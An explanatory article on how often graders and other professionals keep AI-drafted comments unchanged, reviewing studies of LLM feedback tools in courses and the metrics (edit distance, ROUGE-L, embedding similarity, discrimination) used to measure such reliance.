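# Over-reliance on AI-drafted text: how often graders and other professionals keep suggestions unchanged, and what that does to their work

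## What happens when a grader starts from an AI draft

Over-reliance on AI-drafted text means keeping an AI's wording when one should have corrected or rejected it. It can happen whenever a large language model, a program that generates text in response to instructions, writes a draft for someone to keep, edit or discard before sending anything under their own name. Teachers commenting on essays, doctors answering patients' messages and office workers replying to emails may all work this way. Graders, meaning anyone who marks work and writes comments on it, are convenient to study because grading software can store both the draft and the comment the student received.

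### One comment, from essay to student

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) describe running a system called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. In one assignment, students started from the rising preference for oat milk and analysed either a price floor for almond milk or a tax on agricultural water. The teaching assistants marked against a rubric, a list of criteria that an essay either meets or misses. One criterion required students to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption", goods that buyers can swap for one another, but one student called them only "substitutes".

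The system handles each rubric item in three steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o first lists the sentences in which the student tries to address the item, and the software highlights them in the essay. The model then writes a rationale and labels the item as met or missing; its instructions allow "met" only if every required element and term is present and correct. Last, it drafts a comment, which is praise if the item is met and otherwise a question meant to point the student toward the gap without giving away the answer. In its draft comment on the oat-milk essay, GPT-4o acknowledged that the student had brought in substitutes and asked how they might "further explore the relationship between almond milk and its alternatives".

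The assistant then sees the highlighted sentences, the label and two possible comments side by side, the AI's draft and a stock comment from earlier semesters. Lu and colleagues left the box for the final comment empty at first to discourage over-reliance, so the assistant has to click even to keep a draft. The assistant can insert either comment, edit it, ask for a new draft, write something else or leave the item without a comment. The assistant can also flip the label, which makes the software swap the praise for a critical question or the reverse.

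In this case the assistant kept the draft and added one question, "What kind of substitutes are they?" The addition mattered because a student who had already written "substitutes" could read the AI's general question and conclude that nothing was left to fix. The comment went to the student through the course website under the assistant's name. Students knew that the assistants used an AI tool, but nobody told them which comments came from it.

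Other systems put the steps in a different order. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examines Tutoria, a platform for marking short answers that teachers in Brazil have used. The teacher first tags an answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the model then drafts a comment to suit the tag. This leaves the teacher mostly checking the explanation, whereas a FeedbackWriter user can also accept a wrong verdict from the AI. The verdict in a Tutoria draft can still need correcting, though. One draft congratulated a student on a correct statement, and the teacher changed it to "That's a very generic and incomplete answer."

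The Michigan assistants said in interviews that they, too, judged each criterion themselves before looking at the AI's label. That may be true, but there is no way to tell from the system's logs, which look the same whether an assistant checked a label or ignored it.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Adoption means using a suggestion at all, edited or not, and verbatim adoption means using it with no change to the wording. The oat-milk comment was therefore adopted, but not verbatim. Neither term implies that the assistant did well or badly, though some other terms in this field do pass judgement on what people do with a draft.

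Over-reliance implies a fault, because it means accepting a draft that has a flaw. Under-reliance means rejecting a sound suggestion, which takes up the grader's time and may deprive the student of a good comment. The same person can do both in one sitting. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measures both by having participants review AI drafts, some with errors and some without. It counts failing to detect the errors in a flawed draft as over-reliance and rejecting a clean draft as under-reliance.

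Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the grader passes on a wrong suggestion, such as telling a student to add a point that the essay already makes. In an error of omission, the grader misses a problem because the AI did not mention it. For example, if an essay contradicts itself in a way that no rubric item covers, no draft comment appears, and a grader working down the list of drafts moves on without noticing the contradiction.

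The same faulty label can lead to an error of commission or omission. Lu and colleagues report that when a student writes only "substitutes", the AI often marks the criterion as met, although the instructors would not. An assistant who inserts the praise that comes with that label makes an error of commission. An assistant who sees "met" and moves on, leaving the box empty, makes an error of omission, which a count of accepted suggestions won't include. Assistants in the course preferred an AI that was too strict for roughly this reason. They went back to the essay when the AI wrongly marked a criterion "missing", but when it wrongly marked one "met", one assistant said, "I might skip over something."

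The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events. When the aid failed to announce six events, the students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of six wrong prompts, though they knew their gauges were always right. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots and described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For clinical decision aids, Goddard (2012) pooled earlier experiments in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision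 by 26% compared with no advice. In four studies, people abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 6 to 11% of cases. Goddard added that few studies had set out to measure the effect.

### Why a comment is harder to judge than a yes or no

A cockpit prompt is right or wrong, and the gauge next to it shows whether it is right. Most later research used similar tasks. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that studies before it mainly used multiple-choice decisions with a correct answer. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) argue that this approach does not work when students write with AI, because there is no separate recommendation to accept or reject and no signal of correctness to score it against.

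Grading falls somewhere in between. A grader can take or leave a draft comment, but the comment rests on a yes-or-no verdict about a criterion that graders may interpret differently. Before building FeedbackWriter, Lu and colleagues watched experienced assistants apply the criterion "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution". One expected a thorough account of why the solution would work, while another was satisfied if the student named a solution. The second would therefore approve some AI labels that the first would call errors.

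Poor wording can also make a comment only partly right. The oat-milk draft identified the real gap, but its question about it was too vague, so it would have been a mistake either to accept the draft whole or to discard it.

Fluent prose can also hide a weak judgement. The Michigan assistants liked the AI's phrasing, but a model can write equally smooth praise whether or not the student met the criterion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, which would make automation bias more likely with text-writing models than with older aids. None of the studies the review identified tested this directly.

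Edits to AI drafts vary in how much they change the feedback. Some of the Michigan assistants replaced "marginal benefit" with "MB", which didn't change the advice. One Tutoria teacher kept a draft's opening, "Your answer is correct", but replaced the encouragement after it with a warning about possible plagiarism. Borchers and colleagues caution that sorting drafts into edited and unedited, as they did, hides the difference between minor changes and substantive rewrites.

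A comment can also be accurate and still suit almost any essay on the topic. Tailoring is how far a text responds to the particular student, patient or case. Lu and colleagues give two comments on the same criterion, which concerned turning an artificially scarce good into a public good. One began as an AI draft and asked what would happen if insulin, the student's own example, were priced at its marginal cost. The other, which an assistant wrote without AI, was more generic and told the student to consider the solutions discussed in class. Assistants also reuse stock phrases when they have many essays to grade.

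Graders can tailor comments in more ways than by responding to the essay's topic. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes kinds of human comments that were less common in language model output. Some were personal, such as "I love that you stay in contact with the library." Others pointed out that a student's current claim conflicted with an earlier one, which a reader can notice only by reading the full essay. Judges who saw only a selected excerpt rejected some of these comments as invalid. A comment can therefore lose marks for the detail that tailors it to the student, so anyone who scores tailoring needs to have read what the grader read.

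### Two readings of a high keeping rate

If graders send nine in ten AI drafts without changing a word, they may have stopped checking, or the drafts may be good. People can stop checking. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) cites a case study in which Chinese students revising their English academic writing reported mechanically clicking "accept, accept" on everything ChatGPT proposed. But if the drafts are good, graders are right to keep them, and rewriting sound comments to look diligent would waste time that the students could use.

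How often people keep AI suggestions unchanged doesn't show whether they are relying on the AI appropriately or merely complying. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users of an accurate system may follow every recommendation and perform well while merely complying. *Think Before You Accept* treats the frequency of deferring to AI as the wrong measure and asks how closely people's reliance tracks the quality of the suggestions. Answering that requires evidence about the drafts themselves.

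*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback (6.99%) on a mock statistics exam, even though the instructors had given the model correct answers. Two graders could each keep 93% of these comments with very different results. One might discard exactly the 167 faulty comments, while another who discarded 167 at random would send about 155 faulty comments and throw away about 155 sound ones.

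If half of the comments had been faulty, keeping 93% of them would have been damning, because at least 43 of every 100 drafts would have been faulty and sent anyway. The average quality of the drafts therefore helps in interpreting the 93% figure. When most drafts are sound, however, it isn't enough to distinguish a careful grader from a careless one. That requires finding out which drafts were flawed and what happened to them.

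To check the AI's labels in the Michigan course, Lu and colleagues had an expert assess 60 essays on 35 criteria each. The 2,100 judgements took more than 13 hours, and the AI agreed with the expert on 84.6% of them. The comparison did not assess whether the AI's comments were clear or suited the student.

A grader with forty essays left may also see that a drafted comment is too vague and send it anyway. Neither reading allows for this, because both assume that a grader who finds fault with a draft will change it. Borchers and colleagues warn against taking acceptance for agreement or trust, since a teacher may be short of time or may judge that an edit isn't worth the effort.

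## How to measure how much of a suggestion is kept

### Kept out of how many?

Suppose grading software shows its users 100 drafts. The graders use 40 of them and send 30 of those without changing a word. Verbatim adoption is then 30% of drafts shown but 75% of drafts used. Both figures are correct, but the same graders would seem picky if a study reported only the 30%, and would seem to barely look at the drafts if it reported only the 75%.

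In real data, too, the percentage of suggestions kept can depend heavily on which ones are counted. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a university machine-learning course where written comments on homework were optional. After scoring an answer, the 11 teaching assistants clicked a button, and for a random half of the answers a draft comment by OpenAI's o4-mini appeared. They used the draft in 54.15% of the 458 comments they chose to write on those answers, or about 248 times. But they had received 1,410 drafts and usually wrote no comment, so they used less than 18% of the drafts shown. Neither percentage is comparable with one from a course where every answer must get a comment.

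Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, report that in live pilots clinicians made little use of AI-drafted replies and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The finding on use covers all the drafts clinicians were offered, while the finding on editing covers only those they chose to use.

The adoption rate also depends on which drafts count as "shown". One of the assistants in the machine-learning course stopped reading the drafts toward the end of the semester, when the grading had to get done. Those drafts still count as shown, so they lower the adoption rate whether or not they were good. FeedbackWriter also lets assistants request a new draft. If the log counts every new draft as a separate suggestion, an assistant who asks for three and keeps the last has an adoption rate of one in three. It is simpler to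 count one opportunity per comment and compare the final text with the last draft on the screen.

The verbatim rate also depends on the unit counted. A grader who sends ten comments on each essay and always edits exactly one has a verbatim rate of 90% by comment and 0% by essay.

A study has to define what counts as "using" a draft. Mahinpei and colleagues asked the assistants in a short survey after each answer whether they had used it. Someone who reads a draft and then types the same point in other words could honestly answer yes or no. People may also rely on a draft without reporting it, so the researchers measured how similar the draft and the comment were in 432 cases, regardless of the assistant's survey response.

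### Comparing the draft with what went out

The simplest comparison is exact match, which is 1 if the draft and the final text are identical and 0 if they are not. Its average over all drafts shown, or over all drafts used, is the verbatim adoption rate, or how often AI wording goes out unchanged. The rate needs no interpretation, but a deleted comma and a complete rewrite both score 0. The software should ignore differences that no person typed, such as a stray space at the end.

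Edit distance puts a size on the change. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text, counted in words or in characters. A long text has more in it to change, so researchers usually divide by length:

normalized edit distance = number of edits ÷ number of words in the longer text

The result runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. Some studies divide by the length of the draft instead, which can give a result above 1. If a grader keeps a 12-word draft and adds 24 words, the result is 24/12 = 2 when divided by the draft's length and 24/36 = 0.67 when divided by the longer text's length.

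ROUGE-L starts from what the two texts share. Researchers devised it for scoring automatic summaries. It uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call the length of that series L, the length of the draft m and the length of the final text n. Then L/m is the share of the draft that survives, and L/n is the share of the final text that comes from the draft. The usual ROUGE-L score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which simplifies to:

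ROUGE-L F1 = 2L ÷ (m + n)

Suppose an AI drafts this comment on an economics essay: "You discuss the tax on consumers. Who else bears the tax burden?" The grader changes it to "You discuss the tax on consumers. Who else bears the burden? See question 2." Ignoring punctuation, the draft has 12 words and the final comment has 14, with 11 words shared in the same order, so ROUGE-L F1 is 22/26, or 0.85. The grader deleted "tax" and added three words, so the word edit distance is 4, or 0.29 after division by 14. The character edit distance is 20. Exact match is 0, the same score as for a comment the grader wrote from scratch.

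The two shares that ROUGE-L combines are worth reporting separately. In this example, 11 of the draft's 12 words survive (0.92), and 11 of the 14 words sent come from the draft (0.79). The shares differ much more when people cut. One assistant in the machine-learning course told Mahinpei and colleagues, "I really cut down on the templates a lot", meaning the AI drafts. If such an assistant cuts a 40-word draft to 20 of its words, only half the draft survives (0.50), but every word the student receives is the AI's (1.00). ROUGE-L F1 is 0.67, and a reader can't tell either fact from that number. The share of the final text is the better measure of whose words the student reads, while the share of the draft better measures how much of the AI's output was worth having.

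All these scores depend on word order and on the language of the text. Swapping the two sentences of the tax draft, without changing a word, reduces the longest shared series from 12 words to 6 and ROUGE-L to 0.50. One teacher in the study by Borchers and colleagues received a draft in English and sent a comment in Brazilian Portuguese. Word overlap would be close to zero even if the teacher had translated the draft faithfully.

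Comments on the same question will overlap somewhat whoever writes them, so overlap scores also have a floor. A grader who never saw the tax draft might write, "You cover the effect on consumers but not on sellers." That comment shares "you", "the", "on" and "consumers" with the draft, in that order, which gives a ROUGE-L of 8/22, or 0.36. A study can estimate the floor by scoring drafts against comments from graders who did not see them. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether an overlap of 0.4 means light borrowing or none.

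### Small edits that change the meaning

Edit distance dates from the 1960s. do Carmo (2019), in *Edit distances do not describe editing*, traces it to work on typing errors and on error-correcting codes, and from there to the scoring of machine translation. The version that translation researchers use most is the translation edit rate, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined as:

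translation edit rate = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

A reference is a correct translation by a person. An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of a single word, or a "shift", which moves a run of words of any length to another place. Swapping the two sentences of the tax comment would therefore count as one edit.

Snover and colleagues gave an example of how the rate can mislead. The machine's version had "this week the Saudis denied" where the reference had "Saudi Arabia denied this week", and it left out the word "American" before a newspaper's name. The meaning is nearly the same, but the rate is 31% (4 edits over 13 words).

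Snover and colleagues had a person edit the machine translation until it was fluent and correct, then counted the edits needed to turn the original output into that version. This count, which they called the human-targeted rate, was 33.5 edits per 100 words in their test, against 49.6 when they compared the same output with translations that people had written independently. A grader who edits a draft also produces a corrected version of that draft, so the translation field's results on the human-targeted rate are the ones that apply to grading. But Snover and colleagues coached their editors to make as few changes as they could. Graders aren't asked to do this, and their edits may be corrections or matters of taste.

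The opposite error is more serious for anyone studying over-reliance. Suppose a draft reads, "Your second paragraph does explain why sellers bear part of the tax." The grader finds no such explanation in the paragraph and inserts "not", so the student receives the opposite judgement. The table compares that edit with the edit to the tax comment, which did not change the AI's judgement.

| Measure | Drops "tax", adds "See question 2" | Inserts "not" |
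|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Word edit distance | 4 | 1 |
| Normalized edit distance | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Share of draft that survives | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Share of final text from draft | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Exact match is the same for both, but every other measure makes the reversal look like the smaller change. A study that treated a ROUGE-L above 0.9 as acceptance of the AI's advice would count this grader as having accepted it.

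Semantic similarity might seem to be the cure, since it is meant to compare meanings. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Embedding similarity is useful when people paraphrase. It would rate the two sentences about the Saudis as close, and with a multilingual model it could handle the comment in Portuguese. However, it handles negation badly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a long sentence about grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gives a higher score, 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that such scores mainly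 reflect what a text is about, so two comments that disagree about the same paragraph can still score as similar.

This limits what one can conclude from a high score. Borchers and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between drafts that teachers had edited and the versions they sent, and took this as a sign that most edits shortened the comment without correcting it. They may well be right, since the average length of the edited comments fell from 48 words to 41. But the average similarity would be about the same if a fair number of the edits had reversed the verdict. To find such reversals, someone has to read each edited draft alongside the version sent, or at least search the pairs for changed negations, numbers and verdicts. If the software stores the verdict separately from the comment, as FeedbackWriter does, the log can record when a grader overrules the verdict.

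### Edits as a measure of effort

Translation agencies wanted to know how much work it takes to correct machine translations, so researchers distinguish three kinds of effort. Technical effort is the number of changes, temporal effort is the time they take, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find and fix the problems. Edit distance measures only technical effort. If it tracked the other two closely, one could judge a grader's diligence from the finished comments.

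The human-targeted edit rate tracks editing time moderately well. In *Estimating post-editing effort*, Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019) had five professional translators correct 1,047 passages machine-translated from English into Spanish. The researchers ranked the passages by seconds of editing per word and by several other measures, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with editing time per word was 0.69 for the human-targeted edit rate and 0.76 for keystrokes per character. When they used one translator's edit rate to predict the average time of the other four, the correlation fell to between 0.45 and 0.62, depending on the translator.

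Results are similar for text written by language models. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, gave four accounting experts the same 200 answers by a Claude model, along with correct reference answers, and timed their edits. Editing time had a correlation of 0.68 with edit distance in characters, but only 0.42 with translation edit rate. Its correlation with ROUGE-L was −0.62, which is negative because more overlap goes with less editing time.

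Pasting is one reason edit distance doesn't track editing time closely. An expert can paste a paragraph from the reference answer in two seconds, but edit distance counts every character of it. Devatine and Abraham tried a measure based on file compression, which counts the new chunks needed to describe the final text given the draft. A pasted block counts as roughly one chunk if its source is also included in the comparison. When they added the reference answer to the draft before comparing, their measure's correlation with editing time rose from 0.71 to 0.81, while that of ordinary edit distance fell to 0.59. Graders also paste text, as when a FeedbackWriter user replaces the whole draft with the stock comment in one click.

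Reading takes time even when it leads to no edit. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors as they corrected English sentences, some of which grammar software had already cleaned up. Deciding whether a sentence needed any correction had one of the larger effects on the time. A model that predicted the time from the number and type of edits reached a correlation of 0.565, explaining about a third of the variation. Its predictions were off by 16 seconds or more on average, when a typical sentence took about 30. So a reader may have spent effort on a draft they left unchanged, and a low edit rate is poor evidence that nobody checked.

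A high edit rate is weak evidence that people checked the text. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with specialists in language technology as they corrected machine translations. The two groups' edit rates differed by more than ten points. The suggested reason is that translators know and follow the guidelines for this kind of work. People can also miss errors while editing. Snover and colleagues had a second set of annotators check the first set's corrected sentences and found small remaining errors, mostly in tense and agreement. The first set had tended to favor the machine's wording.

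Keystroke and time logs record the editing process more directly. The usual measures are keystrokes per character of the draft and seconds per word from when the draft appears to when the person moves on. A log can show that someone rewrote a sentence twice and then restored the AI's version, which a comparison of finished texts cannot. But do Carmo points out that logs are full of abandoned and repeated actions that match no word in the final text. The software in Scarton and colleagues' study recorded the keyboard but not the mouse, which may be why keystrokes predicted time less well for one of the five translators. Breaks also inflate the recorded time. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, a study of professional translators, dropped pauses of more than five minutes, and Vadehra and colleagues discarded any sentence that took over 250 seconds.

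Review time is most informative about over-reliance when it is very short. The AI drafts that Borchers and colleagues examined averaged 43 words, which take 8 to 13 seconds to read at ordinary speeds of 200 to 330 words a minute. A teacher who approves such a draft after two seconds has not read it through, let alone compared it with the student's answer. A longer time, such as a minute, doesn't show that the teacher read the draft, because they may have spent it on the student's work or on something unrelated.

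### Why averages mislead

Two courses can have the same mean ROUGE-L between draft and comment, say 0.60, when graders use the drafts very differently. In the first course, every grader reworks every draft to about the same extent, so all the scores lie near 0.60. In the second, graders send 40 of every 100 drafts unchanged and write the other 60 comments themselves, and those comments score about ⅓ because of chance overlap with the drafts. The mean is still (40 × 1 + 60 × ⅓) ÷ 100 = 0.60, although students in the second course never get an adapted draft.

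Mahinpei and colleagues report a mean of 0.60 and conclude that assistants adapted the drafts rather than just copying them. Their interviews support this conclusion for some assistants. The mean can't be used as evidence for it, because it includes comments whose writers said they had not used the draft and combines an average of 0.76 for graduate assistants with 0.51 for undergraduates.

An average similarity score can also mostly reflect how many drafts were left unchanged, rather than how much teachers edited the others. Borchers and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 across all 1,349 comments in their data, but teachers left 1,050 of the drafts unchanged, and each of those scores 1 by definition. The mean for edited comments alone is the 0.88 mentioned above.

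Reporting the distribution is better. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) sorts segments into those with no edits, those with at least one and those with more than five. Grading comments are short, so five edits may change most of a comment. Bands based on normalized distance would suit them better. A histogram would work just as well, and would show a single peak at 0.60 for one of the two imaginary courses and two separate peaks for the other.

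Results per person matter for the same reason. Sarti and colleagues found that whether a translator left a machine's sentence unchanged depended heavily on who the translator was, and *DivEMT* (2022) shows large differences between translators in how many sentences they left unchanged. A pooled rate gives most weight to whoever handled the most text. If one teacher keeps all of 400 drafts and nine others receive ten drafts each and edit every one, the pooled verbatim rate is 400 out of 490, or 82%, even though nine of the ten teachers kept none unchanged. The Tutoria teachers in Borchers and colleagues' study handled an average of 11.5 drafts each, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few must have handled far more than the rest.

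The number of people also limits how far the results generalize. The machine-learning course supplied 458 comments but only 11 assistants, and another 11 might have behaved quite differently.

### Discrimination

None of the measures so far involves the quality of the draft. Discrimination does. It is the acceptance rate for sound suggestions minus the acceptance rate for flawed ones:

discrimination = (sound drafts accepted ÷ all sound drafts) − (flawed drafts accepted ÷ all flawed drafts)

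In the statistics exam example, the grader who discarded exactly the faulty comments has a discrimination of 1, and the one who discarded the same number at random has a discrimination of 0. A grader who accepts or rejects everything also scores 0. A negative score would mean the grader preferred the bad drafts.

Any report of the difference should also include the two acceptance rates. A grader who accepts 100% of sound drafts and 70% of flawed ones has a discrimination of 0.30, and so does a grader who accepts 40% of sound drafts and 10% of flawed ones. But the first grader lets most flawed drafts through to students, while the second rejects most of the sound ones.

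When a draft is flawed, "accepted" should mean that the flaw reached the student, which a count of edits doesn't measure. If a draft wrongly says that an essay omits the burden on sellers, a grader may polish the sentence and still send the false claim. That counts as accepting the flawed draft, even though the text has changed. A grader who instead corrects the claim by adding or deleting one word has done the job while keeping nearly all of the draft.

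All this requires knowing which drafts are flawed. Experts can judge a sample of real drafts, but that is slow and finds few errors when the AI is good. At the error rate of the statistics exam, 100 drafts would contain about seven flawed ones, so a single decision by the grader would change the acceptance rate for flawed drafts by about 14 percentage points.

The other way is to plant errors. Sarti and colleagues inserted 13 critical errors into machine translations before professionals corrected them. They negated statements, reversed the meaning of adjectives, altered numbers and garbled acronyms. They put the same errors in the Italian and Dutch versions to compare the two groups. Because they knew where each error was, they could check every finished translation for it.

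Planted errors show only how well people catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A grader who notices a reversed number may still miss a comment that is too vague to help. Too many planted errors also make people suspicious, so they check more than they normally would. In a live course, a planted error that a grader misses would go to a real student unless someone intercepts it, so this kind of test belongs in training sessions or on old essays.

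### What to log

A study, or an employer that wants to know how its staff use AI drafts, needs at least the following:

- the number of drafts shown, with a rule for drafts that the user asked the software to redo
- the number of texts people sent where a draft was available, the number of drafts they used and the number they sent unchanged, so that readers can work out a rate on any denominator
- the last draft on the screen and the final text, stored as a pair, so that others can apply measures the first study left out
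- the distribution of normalized edit distance or ROUGE-L, for all texts together and for each person
- the time from the appearance of the draft to the decision, with the rule for leaving out breaks
- the acceptance rates for sound and for flawed drafts, from a sample whose quality someone established independently

Software can collect everything on this list except the judgement of quality in the last line, which takes expert time. That judgement is still needed because people can raise their edit rate without improving their work. A grader with a quota for edits can meet it by changing "marginal benefit" to "MB" forty times without checking a single essay. Snover and colleagues had a similar worry, that "crafty annotators" might write longer references to improve their scores, and fixed the formula so that doing so would not help.

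## How often graders keep AI-drafted comments unchanged

Borchers and colleagues analysed logs from 117 teachers using Tutoria and found that they sent students 1,050 of the 1,349 AI-drafted comments (77.8%) without changing a word. The students had written short answers, so teachers could read each answer and its draft comment fairly quickly. The rate might be different for essays.

The logs also come from several different settings. Some of the teachers taught high-school chemistry in Brazil, some were university instructors in an experiment on introductory computer science, and others were commenting on extracurricular work about algorithms and computer architecture. The platform switched from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 partway through. Instructors in an experiment know that researchers will look at their comments, while a chemistry teacher may have a whole class waiting for feedback. Borchers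 and colleagues report a single rate for everyone, which could hide large differences between these groups.

Tutoria writes a draft when the teacher clicks a "Generate Feedback" button, so the 77.8% covers only drafts that teachers requested. Teachers could presumably write a comment from scratch without clicking the button, and that comment would not lower the rate.

Only 834 of the 1,349 messages were distinct, because students give much the same answer to a short question and the model often gives much the same reply. Teachers kept 657 of those 834 messages, or 79%. The acceptance rate doesn't fall when each distinct message is counted once, which suggests that a few stock phrases of praise don't account for most of the acceptances.

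### How much teachers differ

Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft. A quarter edited more than a third of their drafts, and the top tenth edited about two-thirds or more. Borchers and colleagues take this as evidence of strong differences between teachers.

With so few drafts per teacher, chance could produce a similar pattern even if all teachers were equally likely to edit. If each teacher handled three drafts and had a 22% chance of editing any one of them, 47% would never edit anything (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78) and 12% would edit at least two. These figures are close to the real ones.

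Many of the real teachers probably did handle only a few drafts, because a small number of colleagues handled so many. The mean and standard deviation given earlier, 11.5 and 39.6 drafts per teacher, imply how many drafts the teacher behind a randomly chosen draft handled, on average:

mean + variance ÷ mean = 11.5 + 39.6² ÷ 11.5 ≈ 148

At least one teacher must therefore have handled around 150 drafts or more, over a tenth of the data. Teachers probably differ in how readily they edit, as translators do, but to know by how much, we would need the individual rates for teachers with twenty or more drafts.

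The heavy users don't seem to have skewed the overall rate much. With each teacher counted equally, the published percentiles imply that teachers kept between 72% and 87% of drafts on average.

Borchers and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. They trained three kinds of model on two-thirds of the data and tested them on teachers who were not in the training data. The best model reached an AUC of 0.75, which means it would score a randomly chosen edited draft above a randomly chosen unedited one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

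That result is modest and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.77. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling teachers rather than individual drafts. The estimate is near the top of the interval, which may mean that the score depends on one or two teachers with many drafts. A model could also identify the subject from a draft's text, since a comment about the periodic table comes from a chemistry class. If chemistry teachers edited less than computer science teachers, recognizing the subject could be enough to do better than chance.

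Even a much better model of this kind would miss the errors that matter most, such as a draft that wrongly praises an answer, because its input does not include the answer.

### What teachers changed, and whether it helped

Teachers tended to edit the longer drafts, usually making them shorter. To see what these edits removed, Borchers and colleagues sorted the unique messages into types. "Corrective" feedback tells students whether they are right, or gives the right answer, with little explanation. "High-information" feedback adds explanations, strategies or prompts that help students check their own work.

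By their counts, teachers edited 106 of 381 high-information drafts (28%) but only 71 of 452 corrective ones (16%). Editing reduced the share of high-information messages among these 177 drafts from 60% to 48%. Another 7% became bare praise or criticism, a type almost absent from the AI's drafts. The shift is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the test treats the two versions of each message as unrelated samples, so the p-value is rough.

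Borchers and colleagues give reasons to think that some of the edits improved the feedback. Language models tend to explain too much and give away answers that students could have worked out, and long comments are harder to absorb. But cutting an explanation can also remove the part a student needed. The teacher who replaced the AI's congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer" corrected the AI's verdict but didn't tell the student what was missing.

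Nobody measured what students did with the edited and unedited comments, or checked how many of the 1,050 unmodified drafts were wrong, so we can't tell from the study whether the teachers who edited were better graders. The study does show that students read most comments exactly as the model wrote them.

Borchers and colleagues cite *Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that educators forward AI feedback with little change. In that earlier experiment, the researchers tested a platform with 65 university instructors and concluded that it helped them give detailed feedback in less time. Four of the five people behind the Tutoria analysis also worked on the experiment, and the analysis may well have pooled its data, so the experiment shouldn't count as a second, independent rate.

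### When comments are optional

In the university machine-learning course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, assistants had to score every answer but usually skipped the optional comment. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a draft would lead assistants to write more comments.

The 11 teaching assistants, seven graduates and four undergraduates, marked four homework assignments by 88 students. For each assignment, the researchers randomly split the students into two groups. Assistants saw AI-drafted comments for one group's answers to the first question and the other group's answers to the next, alternating through the assignment. A single assistant marked all the answers to each question, so the study compares answers that the same person marked with and without drafts. The drafts appeared only after scoring, to guard against over-reliance.

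Assistants commented on 21.7% of answers without a draft and 32.5% with one, a rise of 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.0). The comments were also longer, averaging about 116 characters without drafts and 200 with them (calculated by dividing the average length over all answers by the share that received a comment).

These estimates may be slightly too low, because several assistants saved drafts they liked and reused them on other answers, possibly including answers in the group without drafts. On the other hand, the extension told assistants when a draft was available, and that message may itself have prompted them to comment.

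Overall, 54% of comments used the draft. The share was 60% on the first assignment, 78% on the second, 43% on the third and 34% on the fourth. These figures leave out drafts that went unused because the assistant wrote no comment. When those drafts are counted, the rise on the second assignment no longer looks like growing enthusiasm. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

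| Assignment | Drafts shown | Comments written | Drafts used | Share of comments | Share of drafts shown | Mean ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 | 159 | 95 | 60% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 350 | 88 | 69 | 78% | 20% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 382 | 137 | 59 | 43% | 15% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 361 | 74 | 25 | 34% | 7% | 0.62 |

The share of displayed AI drafts that assistants used fell at every step. On the second assignment, assistants wrote far fewer comments, and most of those started from a draft.

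Graduate assistants used drafts in 82% of their comments and undergraduates in only 41%, yet the graduates rated the drafts as less useful (2.79 out of 5, against 3.25). Here too, the mismatch disappears when use is measured as a share of the drafts seen. Graduates seldom commented, so they used only 16% of the drafts they saw. Undergraduates used 19%, which is consistent with their higher rating.

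Assistants also rated drafts higher when the student had made a mistake (3.51 against 2.85), although a smaller share of their comments on those answers used a draft (52% against 58%). They used 43% of the drafts shown for answers with mistakes and 10% of those shown for correct answers. One assistant said that students who get full credit don't look at the comments anyway.

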